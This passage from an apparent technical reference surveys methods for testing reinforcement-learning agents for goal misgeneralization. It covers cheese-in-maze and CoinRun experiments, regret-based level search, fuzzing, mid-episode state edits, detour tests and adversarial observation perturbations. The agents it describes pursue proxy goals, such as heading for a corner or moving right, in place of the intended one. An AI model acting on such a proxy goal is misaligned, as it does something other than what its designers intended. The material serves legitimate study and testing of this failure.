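Moving the cheese and moving the mouse are equally small edits, but they test different things. As in the earlier table for the T-shaped maze, moving the cheese away from the corner makes the best route different for each goal, while moving the mouse leaves the best route the same for both.

Changing the start shows how far the mouse's skill extends. A mouse that had memorised one route, like the wandering path that Langosco and colleagues scripted for their agents-and-devices test, would be lost if it started anywhere else. A tester can combine this edit with moving the cheese. If the mouse finds the corner from many different starts while the cheese is there, and then walks to the empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the second result.

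*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into a program that edits mazes. The program treats moving the cheese as an edit that can change whether a maze distinguishes the cheese from the corner, and adding a wall, removing a wall or moving the mouse's start as edits that can't. This rule is approximate, because a new wall or start can cut the mouse off from the cheese. It also depends on which goals the tester is comparing. For example, moving an agent's start to the right of a coin separates pursuing the coin from a tendency to move right.

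### Objects in new places

Langosco and colleagues moved or swapped objects in modified versions of Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates its own levels. Their agents took pixels as input, had no memory and normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles, and it earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random reachable place, the agent generally went past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the same kinds of hazards, so it had kept its skills.

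Langosco and colleagues' training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared its estimates on 950 images, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. However, "the end of the level" only loosely describes the policy's own proxy goal. Results from a variant where the agent could pass through the end wall suggested that the policy simply tends to move right.

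Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. Randomising its position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and went to the end, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory. They varied the range of coin positions rather than how often the position was random, and agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

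Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random positions in a square region in that corner, and made the region larger for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

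Both games tested a visible object against a place. To compare two visible features, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position in the maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. An agent with no preference would be expected to choose the gem about 50% of the time. Because the training target was both yellow and a line, choosing the gem shows a wrong goal only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. This one pairing also doesn't show that colour was the whole reason, because an attraction to gems would produce the same result. Pairing a red gem with a yellow line would separate the two explanations, and Brown and Young's test of every pair of objects does this systematically.

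The last of these games changes the number of objects. The agent walks around a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that collected every key it could find would do well. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions, so that half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward.

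Sometimes the agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Where it got stuck is consistent with what it did in the rest of the maze, and both suggest that it was seeking keys, although an agent stuck in a corner would by itself look like a breakdown.

### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always on the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected it 55.50% of the time, so the agent's result is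 only weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek coins.

With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was aiming for coins. The random program had never learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it would be less likely to survive long enough to pass a coin. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. They then watched the agent play and found that it kept moving right after passing the coin. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

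That level is more informative than the average score because the agent now has to move left to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a second agent, using unlabelled images from the new levels and one piece of human feedback about which of two possible goals was right. In the same situation, this agent went back for the coin. It collected the coin in 71.70% of levels overall, so the first agent's lower score wasn't simply due to unreachable coins.

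In another level, monsters stood near the coin. The first agent stayed on the left, and the second jumped straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' different goals, since touching the coin ends the level and the monsters therefore matter only to an agent that has to get past them. Someone who had watched only the first agent could easily have mistaken its hesitation for a breakdown.

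Shah and colleagues made a better baseline by keeping the same agent and hiding the coin. They tested their original agent over 1,000 episodes for each range of coin positions, then repeated the tests with the coin invisible. The average rewards were nearly identical. Because the same agent played both versions, unequal skill can't distort the comparison as it does with a random program. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, but even their agent that had trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted. It may have had a weak attraction to coins that Shah and colleagues' agent lacked, which would not be surprising given the agents' different networks and training algorithms.

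### One layout can mislead

A single edited level can be as misleading as an average that hides accidents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area in the upper right corner. When the cheese was outside that area, the frozen network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. A tester who tried only one maze could have concluded either that the network had learned the right goal or that it had learned the wrong one, depending on the maze.

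Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They also removed mazes with the cheese in its training area, which left 5,239 runs. Because the mazes have no loops, there is only one direct route to any square, so a mouse that went straight to the corner could not have picked up the cheese on the way.

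The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. A tester who tried three of the mazes at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing it reach the cheese every time.

To see what the choice depended on, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. They used three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. They fitted the regression on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, for each of ten random splits. On average, it correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes", which is a reduction in errors of more than a third. All three weights were negative, so the regression predicted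 a lower chance of reaching the cheese as each distance increased.

The number of steps should matter, since training gave less credit for later rewards. Straight-line distance also helped predict the network's choice after the regression accounted for steps, even though a mouse can't walk through walls. This suggests that the network is more likely to go for cheese that looks close. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps. The two distances usually rise and fall together, and removing the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from the regression lowered its accuracy only to 81.7%.

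"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The regression is consistent with this, but also with a single preference that trades the cheese off against the corner. The regression predicts only whether the network reaches the cheese, and in some mazes the network reached neither the cheese nor the corner. A tester who wanted to know how often the network reached the corner would have to count those runs separately.

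One way to look for such patterns is to change only the position of the object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of a maze with the same walls and the same start for the mouse, but with the cheese in a different square in each. They then coloured each square according to how well the agent did when the cheese was there. The map shows whether an agent succeeds everywhere, only near the corner, or in scattered places.

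### Checking the explanation inside the network

Mazes with distant cheese may differ from other mazes in ways that the regression didn't measure. Mini and colleagues therefore also changed the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a picture to an action. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They inspected these channels and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese's position.

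They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze, leaving the picture of the first maze unchanged. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the network's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both. The 11% is the control, as it measures how much the replacement disrupts the network for reasons other than the position of the cheese.

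The edits also reproduced the effect of distance. In the examples Mini and colleagues present, the mouse went to the substituted position if it was near the corner and ignored it if it was far away. They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, although this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. These results support the behavioural reading because the edits changed the network's apparent information about the cheese without changing the maze or the mouse's starting position.

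The evidence from inside the network is weaker on another measure. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. The average was 1.26% when they took the channel values from mazes with the cheese in random places, and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels seem to carry other information too. Moving the real cheese also redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit to the channels. Other parts of the network must therefore respond to cheese, and an edit that fails to redirect the mouse is not good evidence that the mouse isn't interested in cheese.

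### Searching for levels where the goals come apart

In a large game, a tester can't try every layout and may not know which proxy goal to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a search that works without that knowledge. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the best return any policy could get in a level minus the agent's actual return. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere, so the search tends to find levels that separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the search during training, so that the agent kept practising on the levels the search found.

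Ordinary training can neglect levels where the cheese is away from the corner if they are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels are of this kind. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses nothing in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this mouse. A program that chose levels to maximise regret would concentrate on the 1%, where the mouse might miss almost all of the available return.

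Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings an agent's regret on the worst mixture of levels to within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, the agent's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best on every mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that the search can find the worst mixture.

The experiments used three small gridworld games. One had cheese that was usually in the corner, one had cheese that was usually on a dish, and one had keys and chests. Each agent played 256 test levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal, and was scored on both. The search itself never used the proxy. When separating levels were rare in ordinary training, agents earned little reward for the intended goal in these tests and a lot for the proxy, so their failure was goal misgeneralization.

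In the corner game and the game with keys and chests, this failure continued until about 10% of training levels separated the goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. Every version of the regret search that the researchers tried prevented the failure in the corner game with 1% of such levels, and some did so with fewer. These experiments show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how common the problem is. In the dish game, for example, the researchers repeated the dish six times in the agent's input and showed the cheese once, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish.

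The search depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. An exact figure is unavailable in most practical settings, so one version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the search missed the agents' regret. The most flexible version of the search then did worse than ordinary training. When the best return was calculated exactly, the same version succeeded in every game, even with the rarest separating levels tested, at 1 in 100,000.

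A tester could use the same search on a frozen policy, but estimating the best return from the agent's own record would be an even bigger mistake there. A mouse that always goes to the corner would never earn any reward, so the program would calculate a regret of zero. The tester therefore needs a separate check that the mouse could have reached the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define a distinguishing level too loosely for testing a frozen policy. They count a level if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does poorly at the intended goal. Suppose a wall cuts the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so even one that avoids the cheese is optimal for the proxy, and the level counts. But a mouse whose goal is the corner could also wander into the cheese, so seeing it reach the cheese wouldn't rule out the corner as its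 goal.

### Searching for crashes

Most programs that search for troublesome starting conditions use fuzzing rather than comparing goals. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzing methods with plain random testing, giving each method 12 hours per task and repeating every run five times.

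The tasks ranged from simple to complex:

- In MountainCar, a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The methods changed its starting position.
- In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. The methods changed 15 numbers that describe the start, including the terrain.
- In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car follows a route through city traffic. The methods changed 63 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

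A "crash" here means any failure at the task. The car in MountainCar crashes if it hasn't reached the top within 200 steps, the robot crashes if it falls within 300 steps, and the car in CARLA crashes if it hits something or hasn't reached its destination within 200 steps. Kang and colleagues chose agents that rarely failed from random starts (1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time). The table shows the average number of distinct crashes in 12 hours, with the percentage of test cases that crashed in brackets.

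| Method | How it chooses starts | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | At random | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | Quick changes to promising starts | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | Favours unfamiliar situations | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | Generates starts with a diffusion model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
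| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | Looks for crashes that differ in behaviour | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, although its results in CARLA varied so much between runs that its lead there is uncertain. Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks, mainly because it spends no time choosing the next test. Guiding the search was more useful in CARLA, where each test takes far longer and there are many more possible starting conditions.

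The totals exaggerate how many different problems the methods found. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if either the start or the path that followed differed, so near-copies counted separately. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, those found by MDPFuzz formed only two clusters on average, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. In BipedalWalker, one cluster consisted of forward falls from an unsteady stance at low speed, and another of backward falls. The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different sets of starts, so one method may find crashes in a region where another finds none.

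Crashes can be specific to the method that finds them. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on crashes from QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more.

To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start. This practical version of the solvability check shows that the first agent could have done better, but not what it was doing instead. A robot that falls over has clearly lost competence, but a car that fails to arrive in CARLA might have stalled at a junction or driven skilfully to the wrong place, and both count as crashes. In CoinRun, a crash detector based on missed coins would likewise combine agents that died in lava with agents that ran to the end of the level. It would also leave out every run in which an agent collected the coin by accident,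 even though the agent had the same goal as in the runs where it missed the coin.

A search that maximises crashes also favours starts where the agent's skills are weakest. To find evidence of a wrong goal, the tester should search for starts where the agent does badly at the intended goal and well at a proxy specified in advance. A tester with no proxy in mind can look for one by replaying the crashes, recording where the agent ended up and checking whether it keeps going to the same kind of place. If it does, the tester can try new starts where that place and the intended goal lie in different directions.

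## Changing the state partway through an episode

Some situations arise only after an agent has started acting, so edits to the starting conditions can miss them. For example, a robot may be in mid-stride, or a mouse may already have turned into the right arm of the maze. To test an agent in such a situation, a tester interrupts an episode, changes something and lets the agent carry on. The tester can edit the world, force a few moves or have the agent take over from another player.

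### Saving, editing and continuing

In a simulator, the tester runs the agent to the chosen point and saves the complete state, including variables the screen doesn't show, such as speeds and timers. The tester then loads the save twice, edits one copy and runs the same frozen policy from both. In the T-shaped maze, the tester might save the state when the mouse is halfway along the right arm. In the unedited copy, the mouse walks on to the cheese at the right end. In the edited copy, the tester moves the cheese to the left end. If the mouse turns round, it is following the cheese. If it walks on, it may be heading for the corner, or it may just tend to repeat its last move.

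The two copies share everything before the edit, so earlier chance events can't explain a difference between them. If the policy or the environment is random, chance events after the edit still can, so the tester has to continue each copy many times and compare the averages. The unedited copy should also behave like the original run. If it doesn't, the save has left out part of the state.

For an agent without memory, an edit partway through is the same as a new starting state, because the policy responds only to the current picture. But it is often hard to write down a realistic state for the middle of a task, such as the angle and speed of every joint in a walking robot. Testers therefore often reach one by making the agent take random actions, replaying a recording, or letting a person or another agent play first. Every state they reach this way is possible under the game's rules. When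 another player went first, testers can also compare the agent's behavior with how that player continued. If that player finished the task, it was still possible to finish from that state.

### When memory contradicts the edited world

Suppose the mouse has a memory and saw the cheese at the right end before the tester moved it. If it keeps walking right, its goal may be the corner, or its goal may be the cheese and it relies on its memory more than on the latest picture. Clearing the memory removes the contradiction between the two, but it leaves the mouse in the middle of a maze with no past, which may never have happened in training. It is better to record a real run that leads to the edited state and feed its pictures and actions through the agent up to the point where the agent takes control, so that its memory agrees with the world. If the mouse walks right with its old memory but turns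 left with the rebuilt one, the contradiction explains why it walked right.

Even agents without built-in memory often receive a short record of the past. The agent that Witty and colleagues trained to play Amidar received the current frame and the three before it. After a sudden edit, such an agent briefly receives frames from both before and after the change, which can show an object jumping in a way the game never allows.

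For some agents, the state exists only in the record. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Given the origin, the destination and the turns so far, the network predicts the next turn. A tester can't move this taxi without changing the list of turns, because the list determines where the taxi is.

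Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, changed the network's estimate of its position instead. They found an activation pattern for each intersection and used these patterns to make the network represent the taxi as next to its destination, without changing the list of turns. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded in at least one ride by choosing the turn that would have reached the destination from the substituted position. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but it shows that the network acts on its estimate. The network also carries this estimate forward from step to step. Erasing the positions it had stored at earlier steps damaged the estimate, while erasing the earlier turns did not. An agent like this could therefore keep acting on an outdated position after an edit to the world. A later section covers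 similar problems with transcripts of language-model agents.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and impossible states in Amidar

Witty and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the three groups of states described at the start of this reference, which they call on-policy (the agent's own policy leads there), off-policy (only other play leads there) and unreachable. An unreachable state is certain to be new to the agent, but the agent may have visited an off-policy state while exploring, and a tester who hasn't seen the training runs can't be sure whether it did.

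In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it covers each segment. Touching one of the five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game that they could edit, and trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They produced off-policy states at nine points in the game, from 100 to 900 steps in, using three methods:

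- Human starts: the agent took over from one of four people, who had played 30 games each.
- Agent swaps: the agent took over from another trained agent, with a different network or a different training history.
- Random actions: the agent played normally, took 10 or 20 random actions and then resumed its own policy.

They produced unreachable states with five kinds of edit, all made before play began:

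- removing between one and four enemies;
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path;
- adding a line segment to the grid;
- marking between one and four segments as already covered;
- starting the player in a random place, away from the enemies.

The agent coped worse with the unreachable states than with the off-policy ones. Its episodes were shorter, and it overestimated its future reward by more. In one example, marking a single segment as covered reduced the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though the edit brought the level slightly closer to completion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reachability, because the two groups also differ in when the change happens and what it alters. A drop in performance is easier to explain after one of the five edits, which each change one thing, than after a handover, which changes many.

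Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each edited version of the game to find out how well an agent could do there. The benchmark agents earned 94% of the original agent's normal reward with the added segment, 90% with random player starts, 77% with covered segments, 74% with a moved enemy and only 14% with enemies removed. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so the 14% probably reflects poor training rather than the best achievable reward.

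The original agent did worst with covered segments and with random player starts. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had covered a single segment. This behavior is hard to explain as the pursuit of a different goal. An agent whose goal was to avoid enemies would have moved away from them, and one whose goal was to stay in place would also have stood still in the unedited game. The benchmark agents earned plenty of reward in both settings, so reward was available.

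The network's reward estimates and internal activations also suggest a breakdown. In the unedited game, the estimates were too low about as often as they were too high, and the errors were small. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always predicted more points than its actions earned. Covered segments and random starts also produced last-layer activations unusually far from those in training states, so the agent seems not to have recognised these situations. An agent given more varied experience, by starting every training episode with 50 random actions, earned almost twice as much after human starts and after all five edits.

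Agents may also break down in states that ordinary play can produce. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) edited the cooking game Overcooked before play, making only changes that players could have made, such as leaving an onion on a counter. Rewards fell sharply, and they saw more capability failures than goal misgeneralization. However, they searched for edits that made the agent's usual actions less likely, so their method was better suited to finding confusion than competent pursuit of another goal.

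### Handing over between robots

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran agent swaps on a much larger scale. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, using four training methods. One agent started a run, and another took over partway through. To avoid positions from which a fall was inevitable, Lan and colleagues used only the better half of each first agent's runs and measured how often that agent fell when it continued the run itself.

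For the humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a common method, fell in 3.9% of their own continuations and in 81.6% of those where they took over from other PPO agents. With another method, SAC, the rates were 0.92% and 38.0%. The four-legged robot was easier to keep upright, and its agents fell in at most 10% of handovers.

Videos suggested that agents fell after taking over because each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and had to move the robot into that posture without losing balance. A fall during this correction is weak evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent trying to run forward and one trying to stand still would both need to stay upright. SAC agents also estimated lower future reward in states that led to a fall than in states they survived. A tester could use such estimates to find likely breakdowns, though Witty and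 colleagues' results show that the estimates can be much too optimistic.

### Editing Atari games while they run

The code of the original Atari games is not public, but a tester can overwrite the console's memory during play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used this method to build HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score.

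In Pong, for example, one edit stops the opposing paddle from moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The program checks the ball's direction and keeps resetting the paddle's position, so the edit is a long series of small mid-episode changes that also effectively changes the game's dynamics. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, the edit removes the monkeys and falling coconuts. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the edit stops all the cars.

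Blüml and colleagues compared agents with more than 120 people, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. The table gives average scores in the original and edited games for three of the training methods and for people.

| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
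| Kangaroo, no danger | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games in the comparison. IMPALA agents were the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but their performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts and were "misaligned". The scores support the first claim better than the second, because an agent can rely on a shortcut while still pursuing the intended goal. In Pong, for example, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the heights of the ball and the opposing paddle had a correlation of 99.6% in ordinary play, so an agent could use the paddle to work out where the ball was. When the researchers hid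 the opposing paddle, an agent that had easily beaten its opponent could no longer return the ball. It may still have been trying to hit the ball but been unable to locate it.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the game Kangaroo put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Such an agent could score zero once the monkeys were gone because it would have nothing to pursue, but so could an agent confused by the emptier screen. The tester could put one monkey back, well away from the route to the joey, and see whether the kangaroo goes to it. If it does so competently from several places, a preference for fighting is a much better explanation of the zero score than confusion.

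### Choosing the moment

An edit is most informative where the agent's next actions make a large difference. In an open maze, a wrong step wastes two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, while a wrong step beside a pit can end the episode in failure. One measure of how much the choice of action matters is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions in a state. Attackers who interfere with an agent's observations use similar measures to time their attacks.

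Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find dangerous states without using the agent. Their program runs a depth-first search through the game until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state, such as losing a life. After an unsafe state, it backtracks to the last point with an untried action. This produces one successful route and a record of the states along it where another action led to an unsafe state. In these boundary states, the agent can still survive, but one wrong action may make failure certain.

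If the game is partly random, the program has to repeat each action to see all its possible results. For an outcome with probability $p$, the number of tries needed to see it with confidence $c$ is

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

An outcome that occurs one time in ten therefore needs 22 tries for 90% confidence.

To run a test, the program replays the successful route up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. It also tests states a few steps before and after each boundary state, but only those on the successful route, because once failure is certain, we can't judge the agent's ability to avoid danger from its choices.

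Tappler and colleagues applied this to agents trained on the platform game Super Mario Bros. Each agent played 40 steps after the handover, and the researchers ran every test ten times. An agent that could only run and jump to the right lost a life in 10% of tests at boundary states, compared with about 38% for an agent with the largest set of actions. Agents had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which they had explored most in training. Testing nearby states also revealed failures that tests at the boundary states had missed.

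Boundary states are good for testing an agent's skill, but they are often poor for testing its goals. A Mario agent whose goal is to finish the level and one whose goal is to keep moving right both need to clear the same pit. To separate those goals, the tester needs a moment when they lead to different moves, such as when an agent reaches a decision square in the mazes that Mini and colleagues used. The agent should also normally handle that moment well, so that a wrong turn isn't just a failure of skill.

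### Moving the agent off its route

A detour test displaces the agent and checks whether it makes its way back to its apparent target. Suppose a mouse lives in an open room of 12 by 12 squares, and $(x,y)$ means $x$ squares to the right and $y$ squares up from the lower left corner. In training, it always starts at $(0,0)$, moves right six times and up four times, and finds cheese at $(6,4)$. The tester waits until it has moved right three times, then lifts it from $(3,0)$ to $(4,1)$. Three explanations of its usual path now make different predictions:

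| Explanation | Next moves | End |
|---|---|---|
| It heads for the target | 2 right and 3 up, in any order | $(6,4)$ |
| It resumes a memorised sequence | 3 right, then 4 up | $(7,5)$ |
| It returns to its familiar route | 1 down, 2 right, 4 up | $(6,4)$ |

The size of the room matters. If it were only seven squares wide and five high, the mouse with the memorised sequence would bump into the right wall and then the top wall, and still end up at the cheese. How the tester moves the mouse also matters. If the tester forces a mouse that counts its steps to move right and then up, instead of lifting it, the mouse will treat those moves as part of its sequence. It will then move right once and up four times, ending at $(5,5)$.

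If the mouse goes directly to $(6,4)$ from many different squares, it has a goal-relevant disposition towards whatever is there. The tester must still move the cheese to find out whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the square. If the mouse wanders rather than going directly to $(6,4)$, its policy probably fails away from its usual route.

Vafa and colleagues tested their taxi networks with detours, replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turns it ranked lowest. A network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of rides validly without detours, but only 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and 6% when the chance was 10%. A network trained on random walks did almost as well with a 1% chance as without detours, but its success rate fell to 51% at a 75% chance. Vafa and colleagues took such failures as evidence that the networks had not learned a coherent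 map of the city.

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. In their version of the harshest test, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides, yet its activations contained an accurate map of the intersections and streets. The activations also contained what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. Setting the compass to another direction made the taxi go that way. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

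Researchers traced the taxi network's illegal turns to a failure in how it represents its position. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, a similar pattern can dominate and make the network more likely to choose a turn that doesn't exist there. A single forced turn did no more harm than an ordinary one. Repeated forced turns kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, a situation almost absent from training, and the signal weakened in that situation. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made legal turns more likely again. An agent can therefore fail a detour test while still having both a map and a direction to travel in. Displacing the agent once, early in the episode, tests its goal more cleanly than forcing dozens of moves.

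### Replacing one wrong output with a correct one

The repairs to the taxi network start with a failure and try to remove it, which reverses the usual intervention. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. These agents produce separate outputs for perception, memory, planning and the final decision. If an agent fails to recognise a green door, it may store a wrong memory, plan a wrong route and end up in the wrong room. The final result doesn't show where the error began.

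Their method, CanTest, compares each output with a correct answer, which it gets from sources such as a route planner with the full map and an image-labelling model. For each error in a failed run, it keeps everything before the error, substitutes the correct output and lets the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, correcting that error was enough to save the run. If several corrections work, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest error. In the green-door example, it might correct the perception at step 12, find that the agent reaches the right room, and attribute the failure to perception, even though a better plan at step 15 would also have saved the run.

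To check the quality of the correct answers, Chen and colleagues used them to repair the failures CanTest had found in three navigation agents. The repairs worked in 81.30% to 96.69% of cases, least often for memory and most often for decisions. A rerun can succeed by luck, so a tester should also continue from the same step several times without replacing anything and see how often the failure disappears anyway. The method also needs a reliable source of correct answers, which is harder to get outside a simulator.

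A successful repair locates a failure but doesn't establish whether the agent had the wrong goal. CanTest judges plans against the route to the intended destination. If an agent was told to go to the bedroom but skilfully planned a route to the kitchen, CanTest would record a planning error, and substituting the correct plan might well fix the failure. An agent that planned a hopeless route to the bedroom would get the same label. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to check where the uncorrected plan led and whether the agent plans routes to that place equally well from other starting points.

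## Changing what the agent observes

The edits in the last two sections changed the world. A tester can also change only what the agent sees. In the T-shaped maze, the real cheese might stay at the right end while the mouse's picture shows it at the left end. The mouse chooses its moves from the picture, but those moves take effect in the real maze, and the mouse is rewarded only for reaching the real cheese.

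Testers change pictures in three main ways:

- Random noise changes every pixel a little, without regard to the agent.
- A small optimised perturbation also changes pixels only a little, but an attacker calculates the changes that will do the most harm to a particular agent.
- A meaningful edit shows a different situation that could really occur, such as cheese in another corner, or a road without the pedestrian who is standing on it.

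All three can ruin an agent's score, but meaningful edits reveal the most about its goal because they can show the agent a situation where different goals would lead to different behavior.

### A true state and a false one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to describe such changes. The world is in state $s$, but an adversary shows the agent a different state, $\nu(s)$. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted substitutes. For small perturbations, $B(s)$ usually contains everything that differs from the truth by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel or sensor reading. The value of a state is then

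$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The false state appears only inside the policy. The true state still determines the reward and what happens next.

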